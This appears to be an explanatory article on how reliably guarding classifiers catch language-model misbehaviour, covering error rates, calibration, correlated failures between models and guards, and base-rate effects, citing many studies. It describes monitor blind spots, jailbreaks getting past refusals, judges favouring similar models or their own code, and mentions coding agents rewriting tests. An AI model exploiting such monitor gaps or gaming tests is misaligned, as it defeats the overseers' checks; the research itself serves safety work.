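# How reliably classifiers catch misbehaviour by language models

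## What a guarding classifier does and how its errors are measured

A guarding classifier is a model that checks the inputs or outputs of a language model, called the guarded model, and flags those it classifies as a problem. It may flag harmful content, such as instructions for building a weapon, or cheating, such as a coding agent rewriting the tests its program has to pass.

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. This training sometimes fails, partly because users look for wordings that get around it (jailbreaks), so developers add classifiers as a further layer. OpenAI lists three layers for its 2026 models: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and detection of abuse after the fact. How much the classifiers add depends on how often they are right, which mistakes they make, and whether they fail on the same items as the model they guard.

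### One request, from arrival to delivery

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A classifier may score the request as soon as it arrives. The guarded model then writes an answer. The classifier takes this answer, often together with the request, and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the content is more likely to be harmful. The system compares the score with a threshold the operator has chosen, say 0.5. If the score is below the threshold, the user gets the answer. If it is above, the system either blocks the answer or sends it to a slower model or a person for review. For example, OpenAI (2025) combines automated classifiers with human review to find and block child sexual abuse material.

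Deployed systems do not always follow this order. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it, and automated checks for patterns that appear only across several conversations. Stopping an answer early keeps more harmful text from the user, but the classifier then has to classify an unfinished answer.

A separate classifier has some practical advantages over more safety training for the guarded model. It has one narrow task, whereas the guarded model has to be helpful, correct and safe in the same answer. Engineers can retrain the classifier for a new kind of misuse without affecting the guarded model's abilities. A classifier that runs after the guarded model finishes can also check the whole answer, while the guarded model has to start writing before the whole answer exists. These advantages don't guarantee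 that the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

### Kinds of classifier

A trained guarding classifier works like a sentiment classifier, a simpler system that takes a text such as a film review and returns the probability that its tone is positive. To build a sentiment classifier, developers collect reviews, have people label each one "positive" or "negative", and adjust the model until its scores fit the labels. For a guarding classifier, the labels are "harmful" and "harmless". This task is harder because harm often depends on what the user wants to do with the answer, and tone reveals little about that.

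Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is an early example of a classifier built from a language model. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, meaning they trained it further on a specific task. They used three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses, which Meta's in-house red team (staff who attack the company's own models to find weaknesses) had labelled under six categories of harm or as safe. The classifier receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's reply. Its first output word is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word is the score.

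Inan and colleagues treated classifying prompts and classifying replies as separate tasks because the verdicts can differ. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the reply is to steal one from the zoo. The question is harmless, but the reply falls under criminal planning. They also trained the model to judge text by the list of categories it is given, so "harmful" means harmful under that policy. In some training examples, they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe".

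Most trained classifiers never receive that policy. They have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so changing the policy means retraining them. The alternative is to give a general-purpose language model the written policy and the content and ask for a verdict. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss-safeguard models to work this way. An operator can then revise the policy quickly, though the results depend on how well it is written. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning through a policy takes time and computing power. The company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the reasoning model only on the content they flag. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also use such a two-stage arrangement, called a cascade, along with exchange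 classifiers, which judge a response in the context of the conversation.

A probe does not read text at all. While a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In the linear case it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

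score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ the squeezing function. The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. But because the probe learns from one model's activations, a new model needs a new probe. OpenAI added activation classifiers focused on sensitive domains to the two larger GPT-5.6 models.

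### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

In this invented example, labellers have marked 100 of 1,000 answers as harmful and the other 900 as harmless. The table gives one classifier's results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 5% | 20% | 35% | 0.51 |
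| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 20% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 | 40% | 1% | 87% | 0.71 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier fails to flag. At a threshold of 0.5, it is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier does flag, which is 100% minus the miss rate, here 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. At the same threshold, the classifier flags 125 items and 80 of them are harmful, so its precision is 64%. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and drops sharply if either is low.

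Lowering the same classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 15 more harmful answers but raises 135 more false alarms, nine for every extra catch. Raising it to 0.8 instead avoids 36 false alarms but misses 20 more harmful answers. The best threshold for an operator depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful before any filtering. In ordinary traffic that share is usually far below the table's one in ten, which lowers precision.

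OpenAI leaned towards caution with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family. According to the system card, its safeguards against misuse for hacking block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that this can inconvenience harmless users, who may retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Summary figures can hide the trade-off between missing harmful answers and flagging harmless ones. F1 is 0.71 at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.8, although the classifier misses twice as many harmful answers at 0.8. Accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, rises from 93.5% to 95.1%, though a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90%. On a balanced test set, with as many harmful items as harmless ones, that classifier would reach only 50%, but accuracy still doesn't show which kind of error a classifier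 tends to make. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards on the same balanced items from seven public test sets. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, another small open model, flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Their accuracies, 54% and 68%, don't show that Llama's errors were mostly false alarms and OLMo's mostly misses.

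OpenAI reports that its safeguards reached an early 93.5% recall on key prompts from red-teamers who attempted six new biological test tasks, which means they missed 6.5% of those prompts. A recall figure like this is also informative only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because a classifier can reach any recall by flagging enough prompts.

AUC is a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Joining the table's three rows with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.94, meaning that the classifier correctly ranks about 84,800 of the 90,000 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer.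 This is a good AUC, but the classifier still misses 40% of harmful answers if the operator can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1%. Inan and colleagues report a related measure, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which puts more weight on the harmful class.

### Whether the score means what it appears to mean

Calibration is the match between a classifier's stated probability and how often it is right. As a rough check, 56 answers in the table score between 0.5 and 0.8, and 20 of them (36%) are harmful. If the scores were calibrated probabilities of harm, the share would be between 50% and 80%. So although this classifier ranks answers well, it overstates the probability of harm in the middle of its range. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, which groups items into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across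 the bins, weighted by bin size.

Hu found all six general-purpose models in the comparison overconfident and corrected them with temperature scaling. The method converts a probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant fitted on held-out items, and converts back. With a constant of 2.7, the lowest that Hu fitted, 98% becomes 81%. The correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no decisions at a 50% threshold, because 50% stays at 50% and the order of the items stays the same. An operator with an 80% threshold would have to convert the threshold as well, or the classifier would flag fewer items.

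Human review of a model's least confident answers helps more when the model's confidence ranks its wrong answers below its right ones. Hu simulated a human taking over the half of the items on which a model was least confident. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% on the full set to 8.4% on the remaining half. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from about 32% to 25%. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but its confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong.

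### Where the labels come from

All of these measures compare the classifier with labels, which are judgements by people or models applying a policy. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three reasons why labellers disagree: they misread the task, the policy is vague, or they hold different values. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, which the policy did not clearly address. Better instructions would help with the first problem and a clearer policy with the second, but neither would resolve differences in values.

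Human labellers can disagree widely. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used collection for training and testing guards. The new labels matched the originals on 72% of prompts. Agreement among the new labellers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.55. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, kappa averaged 0.31 and labellers disputed 143 of 525 prompt-and-response pairs. Of the undisputed pairs, 17.5% were labelled harmful. After a fifth rater ruled on the disputes, 23.6% of the whole set was labelled harmful.

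Using models as labellers does not remove the problem. Oesterling and colleagues compared five of them on BeaverTails, another common safety dataset, and every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. Hu found much closer agreement in an audit of 150 items, where two newer models from different companies matched the existing labels with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87. Those models were given the policy behind each label, which may explain part of the difference. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

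Even modest disagreement over labels distorts a measured miss rate when harmful items are in the minority. Suppose a classifier applies the policy to the same 1,000 answers exactly as the policy's writers meant it, but the labellers wrongly mark 18 of the 900 harmless answers as harmful and 10 of the 100 harmful ones as harmless. Only 28 labels in 1,000 are wrong, but the test set now has 108 answers labelled harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. Its measured miss rate is 18 out of 108, or 17%, although its true miss rate is zero.

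Measured performance also depends on the choice of test items. Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts to which an earlier classifier had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, so their 72% describes borderline cases and would understate performance on ordinary ones. Hu instead removed ambiguous statements from ToxiGen, one of the seven test sets, by leaving out those that people had scored 3 on a toxicity scale from 1 to 5. A classifier will tend to do better on such a test than on the traffic it later has to screen.

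## What a classifier adds when it errs as often as the model

A miss rate describes the classifier alone. Users receive harmful content only when the guarded model answers a harmful request and the classifier lets the exchange pass. If each fails on 1% of harmful requests, both may fail on anywhere from almost none of them to the full 1%, depending on how much their failures overlap.

### The joint failure rate

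Let p be the share of harmful requests that the guarded model answers when it should refuse, and q the classifier's miss rate. If the failures are independent, a failure by the model tells us nothing about whether the classifier will fail on that request too, and the share that gets past both is pq. If they are not, the error correlation ρ enters the formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to safeguards for language models:

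share that gets through = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The formula is a rearranged definition of correlation. One variable is 1 for each request on which the model fails and 0 otherwise, and a second variable records the classifier's failures in the same way. Their covariance is the share of requests on which both the model and the classifier fail, minus pq. Their standard deviations are √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)), and ρ is the covariance divided by their product. The failures are independent if ρ = 0 and occur on exactly the same requests if ρ = 1.

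With p = q = 1%, the product pq is 0.01% and the square root is 0.99%. The table shows the result for 1 million harmful requests, of which the model alone would answer 10,000.

| Error correlation | Share that gets through | Harmful answers per million | Reduction due to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 | 100-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1,090 | about 9-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 3,070 | about 3-fold |
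| 0.5 | 0.51% | 5,050 | about 2-fold |
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | none |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the model's errors and the classifier's produces eleven times as many harmful answers as no correlation. When errors are rare, pq is tiny, so nearly all joint failures come from the correlation term. When the two error rates are equal, the classifier misses a share q + ρ(1 − q) of the model's failures, which is close to ρ when q is small. At ρ = 0.3, a classifier that misses 1% of harmful requests overall misses 31% of those on which the model fails.

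Values of ρ are hard to compare between systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that ρ can reach 1 only if the model and the classifier fail equally often. If the model fails on 1% of harmful requests and the classifier on 10%, the highest possible ρ is about 0.30, and at that value the classifier misses every request on which the model fails. The classifier therefore doesn't reduce failures at all, although in the table it reduces them threefold at a ρ of 0.3. The classifier's miss rate on the guarded model's failures is easier to interpret, and multiplying it by p gives the share of harmful requests that get past both.

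### Overlapping errors and large volumes

People who say that a classifier needs to be much better than the model it guards may mean one of two things. One is that the classifier errs on the same requests as the model, so it removes few of the failures. The other is that even if the errors are independent and the classifier removes many failures, the rest still do too much harm in total, given the number of requests and the harm each miss does.

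Suppose a chatbot receives 1 million harmful requests a year, and the model and the classifier each fail on 1% of them, independently. The classifier cuts the number of harmful answers from 10,000 to 100. Most operators would be satisfied with that if the requests were for insulting poems. But if 10,000 of the requests ask for help with a weapon that could kill many people, one of those gets a useful answer each year on average. An operator who could accept one such answer in a century would need to cut the joint failure rate by a factor of 100, for example with a classifier that misses 0.01% of these requests instead of 1%.

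The volume argument depends only on an estimate of the traffic and a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, not on evidence about how models fail. It would apply equally to a classifier ten times better than the model if the harm were ten times worse or the traffic ten times heavier. The overlap argument is a claim about how models and classifiers behave, and experiments can show it to be wrong.

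The two problems also call for different remedies. With independent errors, halving the classifier's miss rate halves the number of harmful answers, and adding another independent layer that misses 1% cuts the number by a factor of 100. With strongly overlapping errors, a lower miss rate may change nothing, if the classifier newly catches only requests the model already refused. Both problems can occur together. At ρ = 0.3, about 31 of the 10,000 weapons requests would get through each year, instead of the one expected with independent errors.

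### Why the errors might coincide

Many guarding classifiers are built from the same open models as the systems they guard. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, includes guards fine-tuned from Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Guards built on Qwen generally detected unsafe content better than guards of similar size built on the others, and within one family of guards, a larger base model improved detection. Some of a guard's ability therefore comes from its base model. The guard may also inherit gaps, such as a dialect that the base model handles badly, and a guarded model with the same base would have the same gaps. These shared gaps are an inference, because *TRACE* compares guards only with each other.

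Shared training data could have the same effect. If a developer uses the same harmful prompts to train the guarded model to refuse and to train the classifier, a disguise missing from those prompts is new to both.

Errors can also coincide when the two systems have nothing in common, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose 95% of harmful requests are blunt, and neither system ever fails on them. The other 5% are well disguised, and each system fails on 20% of those, independently of the other. Each system then fails on 1% of harmful requests overall. But both fail on 20% × 20% × 5% = 0.2% of harmful requests, which is twenty times the product of their overall failure rates (1% × 1% = 0.01%). The correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0.19.

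Alotaibi and Ahmed found a large effect of this kind among six safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. These included a filter for unlikely word sequences and two probes, but no guard model. The average task-by-task correlation between their failures was 0.59. It fell to 0.17 once the analysis controlled for how easily the unprotected model carried out each harmful task. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, the same control explained only about a third of the correlation.

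Some items are ambiguous for any reader or carry the wrong label. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) breaks down 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of a classifier for model responses. Two thirds were genuine errors by the classifier, 19.4% were wrong labels in the test sets and 18.1% were disagreements over the policy, with some errors counted under two causes. On a mislabelled item, the model and the classifier can both count as failing although nothing harmful got through, so wrong labels may make the measured overlap between their failures larger than the real one. Where people disagree about the policy, the overlap may be real, and more training on the same policy would not remove it.

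In other cases the text lacks the information a classifier needs. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) examines a language model that translates typed commands into actions for industrial machines, where the same command can be safe or dangerous depending on what the machine is doing. The model had no instruction to reject unsafe commands, and it proposed actions for 123 of 132 commands labelled hazardous. Llama Guard 3 received neither the machine's state nor its safety rules. It flagged none of a group of 28 commands involving interlocks, which are rules that block an action while the machine is in a particular state. Another guard, Granite Guardian 3, flagged 12 of the 28 but also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands. A more accurate text classifier would not help much here, because it would still lack the machine's state.

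### Evidence from models that answer and mark questions

The largest studies of shared errors use exam questions, where the right answer is known. Raw agreement is a poor measure, since two models that are each right on 90% of questions, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

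similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that both models pick the same option when each samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. As with Cohen's kappa, a score of 0 means chance agreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine language models judge whether other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions were right, without seeing the correct solutions. The answers came from 39 models in all. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation could arise because good models resemble good judges, but after controlling for accuracy it was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked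 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% against 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a classifier and the model it checks may share more mistakes as developers use stronger models for both.

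*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs chose the same wrong option more often when they shared a developer or an architecture. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they shared neither.

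Kim and colleagues graded language models by comparing their answers with another model's. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had given the same one. A classifier could similarly miss a harmful answer if its base model would have given the same answer and treated it as acceptable. In that case, buying the classifier and the model it guards from different companies would give only limited protection.

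Neither study gives a value of ρ for a safety guard. The 60% on Helm is a share of the questions that both models got wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often both are wrong. A guard with only two verdicts can be wrong about a harmful item in only one way, so there is no choice among wrong answers. Fine-tuning on thousands of safety labels might also make a classifier's errors differ from its base model's, and tests on exam questions can't show whether it does.

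### Tests of safeguards on the same items

Checks on AI agents provide a closer test. An agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database with one command, so some operators pass each proposed action through several checks before it runs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often such checks fail together on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Two of the checks were language models that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%, the almost tenfold cut expected from the multiplication argument. Both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions (ρ = 0.43), so adding the second model only halved the misses.

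Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate, ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer). These two judges are equivalent to 1.3 independent layers. Using judges from different companies was not clearly better. A DeepSeek model, tested on two of the three sets of actions, made errors that correlated with those of all four other judges, about as strongly as the errors of judges from one company correlated with each other.

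Combining a judge with a different kind of check worked much better. Yang's rule layer, a set of 174 text patterns, missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions on its own. Together with one of the judges that missed 10.5%, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This doesn't prove independence, and on a set of commands from another team, the rules' and judges' misses overlapped more. The rules are also brittle, missing 53% of dangerous actions that involved cloud services and similar infrastructure, which they did not target.

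Yang also added a pack of cloud rules to the rule layer. This cut the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed, so the whole system did not improve, as the overlap argument predicts. However, all of Yang's judges were general chat models working from a prompt. The overlap between their errors and a trained classifier's remains untested, as does the overlap between the errors of any of these checks and those of the agent whose actions they judge.

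In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared a trained guard with the models it might protect. They gave 15 open models 2,248 reworded requests, 1,712 of them harmful, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. The median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 39.5% of the harmful requests when its threshold was set to give the same number of false alarms as each model. The guard and the models therefore had roughly similar error rates on this difficult set.

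The errors of Llama Guard 3 and the models overlapped heavily. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 19% of the harmful requests that the models answered. If the errors were independent, it would have flagged 39.5%, the same share as for all harmful requests. If these medians came from a single model, about 55% of the harmful requests would get past both the model and the classifier, compared with 41% under independence, and ρ would be roughly 0.6. Mishra and colleagues also cite a finding by Karne (2026) that guards and internal monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne's explanation is that explicit wording triggers both the refusal and the flag.

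One weakness of the 0.6 estimate is that many of the "failures" the guard missed could not have hurt anyone. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused in words that were not on the list. The guard also saw only the requests, so the experiment can't show how many of the 13 it would have caught from the replies.

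Alotaibi and Ahmed got a more favourable result with a guard model. They tested Vicuna-7B, with and without each safeguard, on 800 prompts that an automated search had optimised to get harmful answers. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 73.5% of them. An 8-billion-parameter guard that checked both requests and responses blocked 786 of the 800, and about 11 of the remaining 14 led to harmful answers. If the guard's misses had been unrelated to the model's failures, about 10 of the 14 would have led to harmful answers. The errors were therefore close to independent, but the guard was far more accurate than the model, so we can infer little from this result about a pair with similar error rates. With the guard in place, a second search method got harmful answers on 19% of tasks, compared with 3% for the first, so the guard's advantage depends on how the prompts were made.

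### Judging a text and producing one

The best argument against expecting the model and the classifier to fail on the same items is that they do different tasks. A 1% failure rate means that the guarded model fails on 1% of harmful requests, while a classifier that checks responses misses 1% of harmful responses, usually in a test set that other models helped to write. The two systems can therefore have the same failure rate and fail on quite different items.

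A guarded model may answer a request for a poison recipe because the request is presented as a scene in a novel. The answer still contains quantities and steps, and a classifier that reads only the answer never receives the fictional framing. That classifier may instead miss short replies, or replies whose meaning depends on the request. An exchange classifier, which reads both the request and the answer, can interpret those replies better, but it also receives the framing that led the model to answer.

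Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested how much the position of a mistake matters. The benchmark places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measures how often the model still arrives at the right answer. The errors range from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

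Fourteen open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning were, on average, less likely to correct an error in their own reply than the same error in a user message. This blind spot, measured as the relative drop in the correction rate, averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in user messages would correct about 28% of them in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models were often able to correct mistakes that they otherwise missed.

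This favours a separate classifier, even one built from the guarded model itself, because it receives the text to judge rather than to continue. But most of Tsui's errors were planted, and a model may spot a planted error more easily than one it would make itself. Tsui also collected mistakes in mathematics and factual answers that models had made on their own and failed to correct. When the models received these as user messages, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. If those rates carried over to safety, a copy of the guarded model would catch very few of the model's failures. The rates may understate what a classifier would catch, though, since Tsui required the right answer and a classifier only has to flag the error.

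In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rating instead of a correction and got much better results. Models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, while the projects' own test suites determined which patches worked. When a model rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, the AUC was 0.99, close to a perfect ranking. Models could thus recognise a faulty patch they had just written when it was presented as someone else's text, which suggests that judging a patch was easier for them than producing a correct one.

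The advantage shrank when the model rated the patch in the same conversation where it had written it. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the rating came in a later turn and to 0.89 when it came in the same reply. In a related test with insecure code, approval became up to five times more likely. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the position of the text in the conversation mattered more than the stated author. A guarding classifier normally starts from a fresh context, which avoids this problem.

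It is uncertain how far the 0.99 carries over to harmful content, because judging harm depends on a policy and sometimes on specialist knowledge, whereas a patch either passes its tests or fails them. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists the kinds of response its classifier got wrong before further training, which include subtle harm in areas such as privacy and drugs, and responses that first refuse and then comply. A response that refuses and then complies is a failure of the guarded model, so a classifier that is weak on such responses has its errors concentrated where it is needed. A test set with few of these responses would understate the classifier's miss rate.

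Khullar and colleagues measured a gap of this kind. When a model rated another model's patches, the AUC was 0.99, even when the conversation presented the patches as its own. A developer who tested the monitor only on other models' code would have expected 0.99 in use, but got 0.89 to 0.92 when the monitor rated its own code. The equivalent precaution for a classifier that guards a model is to measure its miss rate on harmful responses produced by that model.

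## Rare harms, unequal costs and the Redwood injury classifier

Even a classifier that rarely misses harmful responses from the model it guards can be hard to use, because when harmful exchanges are rare, most of what it flags may be harmless. The operator must decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss, and needs a very large test to measure how often the classifier misses anything. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, faced all these problems in 2022 when it tried to build a classifier that practically never failed.

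### Precision when harm is rare

Let b be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The classifier correctly flags a share b(1 − m) of all exchanges and wrongly flags a share (1 − b)f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 100 of 1 million exchanges are harmful, and a classifier has 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Precision is 99 / 10,098, or just under 1%, so a reviewer would find an average of one harmful exchange in every 102 flagged.

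At a base rate of 1%, the million exchanges would include 10,000 harmful ones. The same classifier would flag 9,900 of them, along with 9,900 harmless exchanges. Half of all flags would be wrong, even though the classifier misclassifies only 1% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones.

The table gives the precision of a classifier with 99% recall at other rates.

| Base rate | Precision at 1% false alarms | at 0.1% | at 0.01% |
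|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

When the false-alarm rate of a classifier with high recall equals the base rate, about half its flags are wrong. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. In the million exchanges, raising recall from 99% to 100% would find one more harmful exchange, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would spare reviewers about 9,000 harmless ones.

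When harm is rare, a classifier's precision can be much lower than on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, used synthetic messages to test a commercial service that screens for fraud and abuse, in a study commissioned and paid for by a software company. On English messages about social engineering (attempts to trick people into giving up money or access), the service flagged 92.5% of the harmful messages and 4.3% of the harmless ones. Its precision was 95.7%, because about half the messages were harmful. If only 1% had been, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%. Many of the harmless messages were deliberately difficult, though, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary messages could be lower.

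A cascade, in which a second classifier screens the exchanges flagged by the first, can raise precision. In the first example, about 1% of the 10,098 flagged exchanges are harmful, a hundred times the rate in the original traffic. If the second classifier has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, it flags 98 of the 99 harmful exchanges and 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. About half the final flags are then correct, but the cascade misses one more harmful exchange than the first classifier alone. The gain is smaller if both classifiers flag the same harmless exchanges, such as chemistry homework.

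Because false alarms dominate, operators need to know a classifier's recall at a very low false-alarm rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) finds that when language models reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, they were generally more accurate than when they answered directly, but their recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was lower.

### Setting the threshold by cost

How many false alarms are too many depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the classifier passes the item, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it flags the item, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

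(1 − p) × C_false alarm < p × C_miss

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule and points out that the best decision may go against the more probable answer. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

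By the same reasoning, a classifier with a precision of 1% can be worth running. In the million exchanges, it prevents 99 harmful outcomes and raises 9,999 false alarms, so it is worth running if a miss is more than 101 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad, the threshold falls below the base rate of 0.01%. Blocking every exchange, which amounts to not running the model, would then be better than passing every exchange, and a classifier is useful only if it can identify exchanges that are safer than average.

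The costs must include every consequence of a decision. If a human reviews every flagged item, the operator pays for the review whether or not the item is harmful. If each review costs R and the reviewer is always right, the operator should flag an item when p × C_miss exceeds R, so the threshold for p is R / C_miss. Elkan criticises a well-known set of loan data for a mistake of this kind. Its cost table makes refusing a loan more expensive when the customer would have repaid it, although the bank's cash flow after a refusal is the same either way.

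### Why the threshold needs good calibration

The rule works only if p is the real probability of harm. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, developers can set the threshold directly from how bad each kind of error is if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 5%. If an overconfident classifier gives an item a 1% probability of harm, the item passes. The mildest of Hu's temperature corrections would raise that 1% to 15%, so the classifier should have flagged the item. A classifier can make this mistake and still have a good AUC.

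Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine open guards on 12 public datasets. Even the best guards had average calibration errors of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. On prompts altered by jailbreaks, WildGuard's verdicts were mostly right, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its probabilities were unreliable, with a calibration error of 34.9%.

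Newer guards can have the same weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that WildGuard and the more recent Qwen3Guard are among the strongest classifiers in its comparison, but their confidence estimates are less reliable than those of its own guard, which has an average calibration error of 8.75%. The paper also measures the share of items that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This share matters when decisions weigh how bad each kind of error is, because a harmful item that the guard confidently labels harmless can get through even a cautious threshold.

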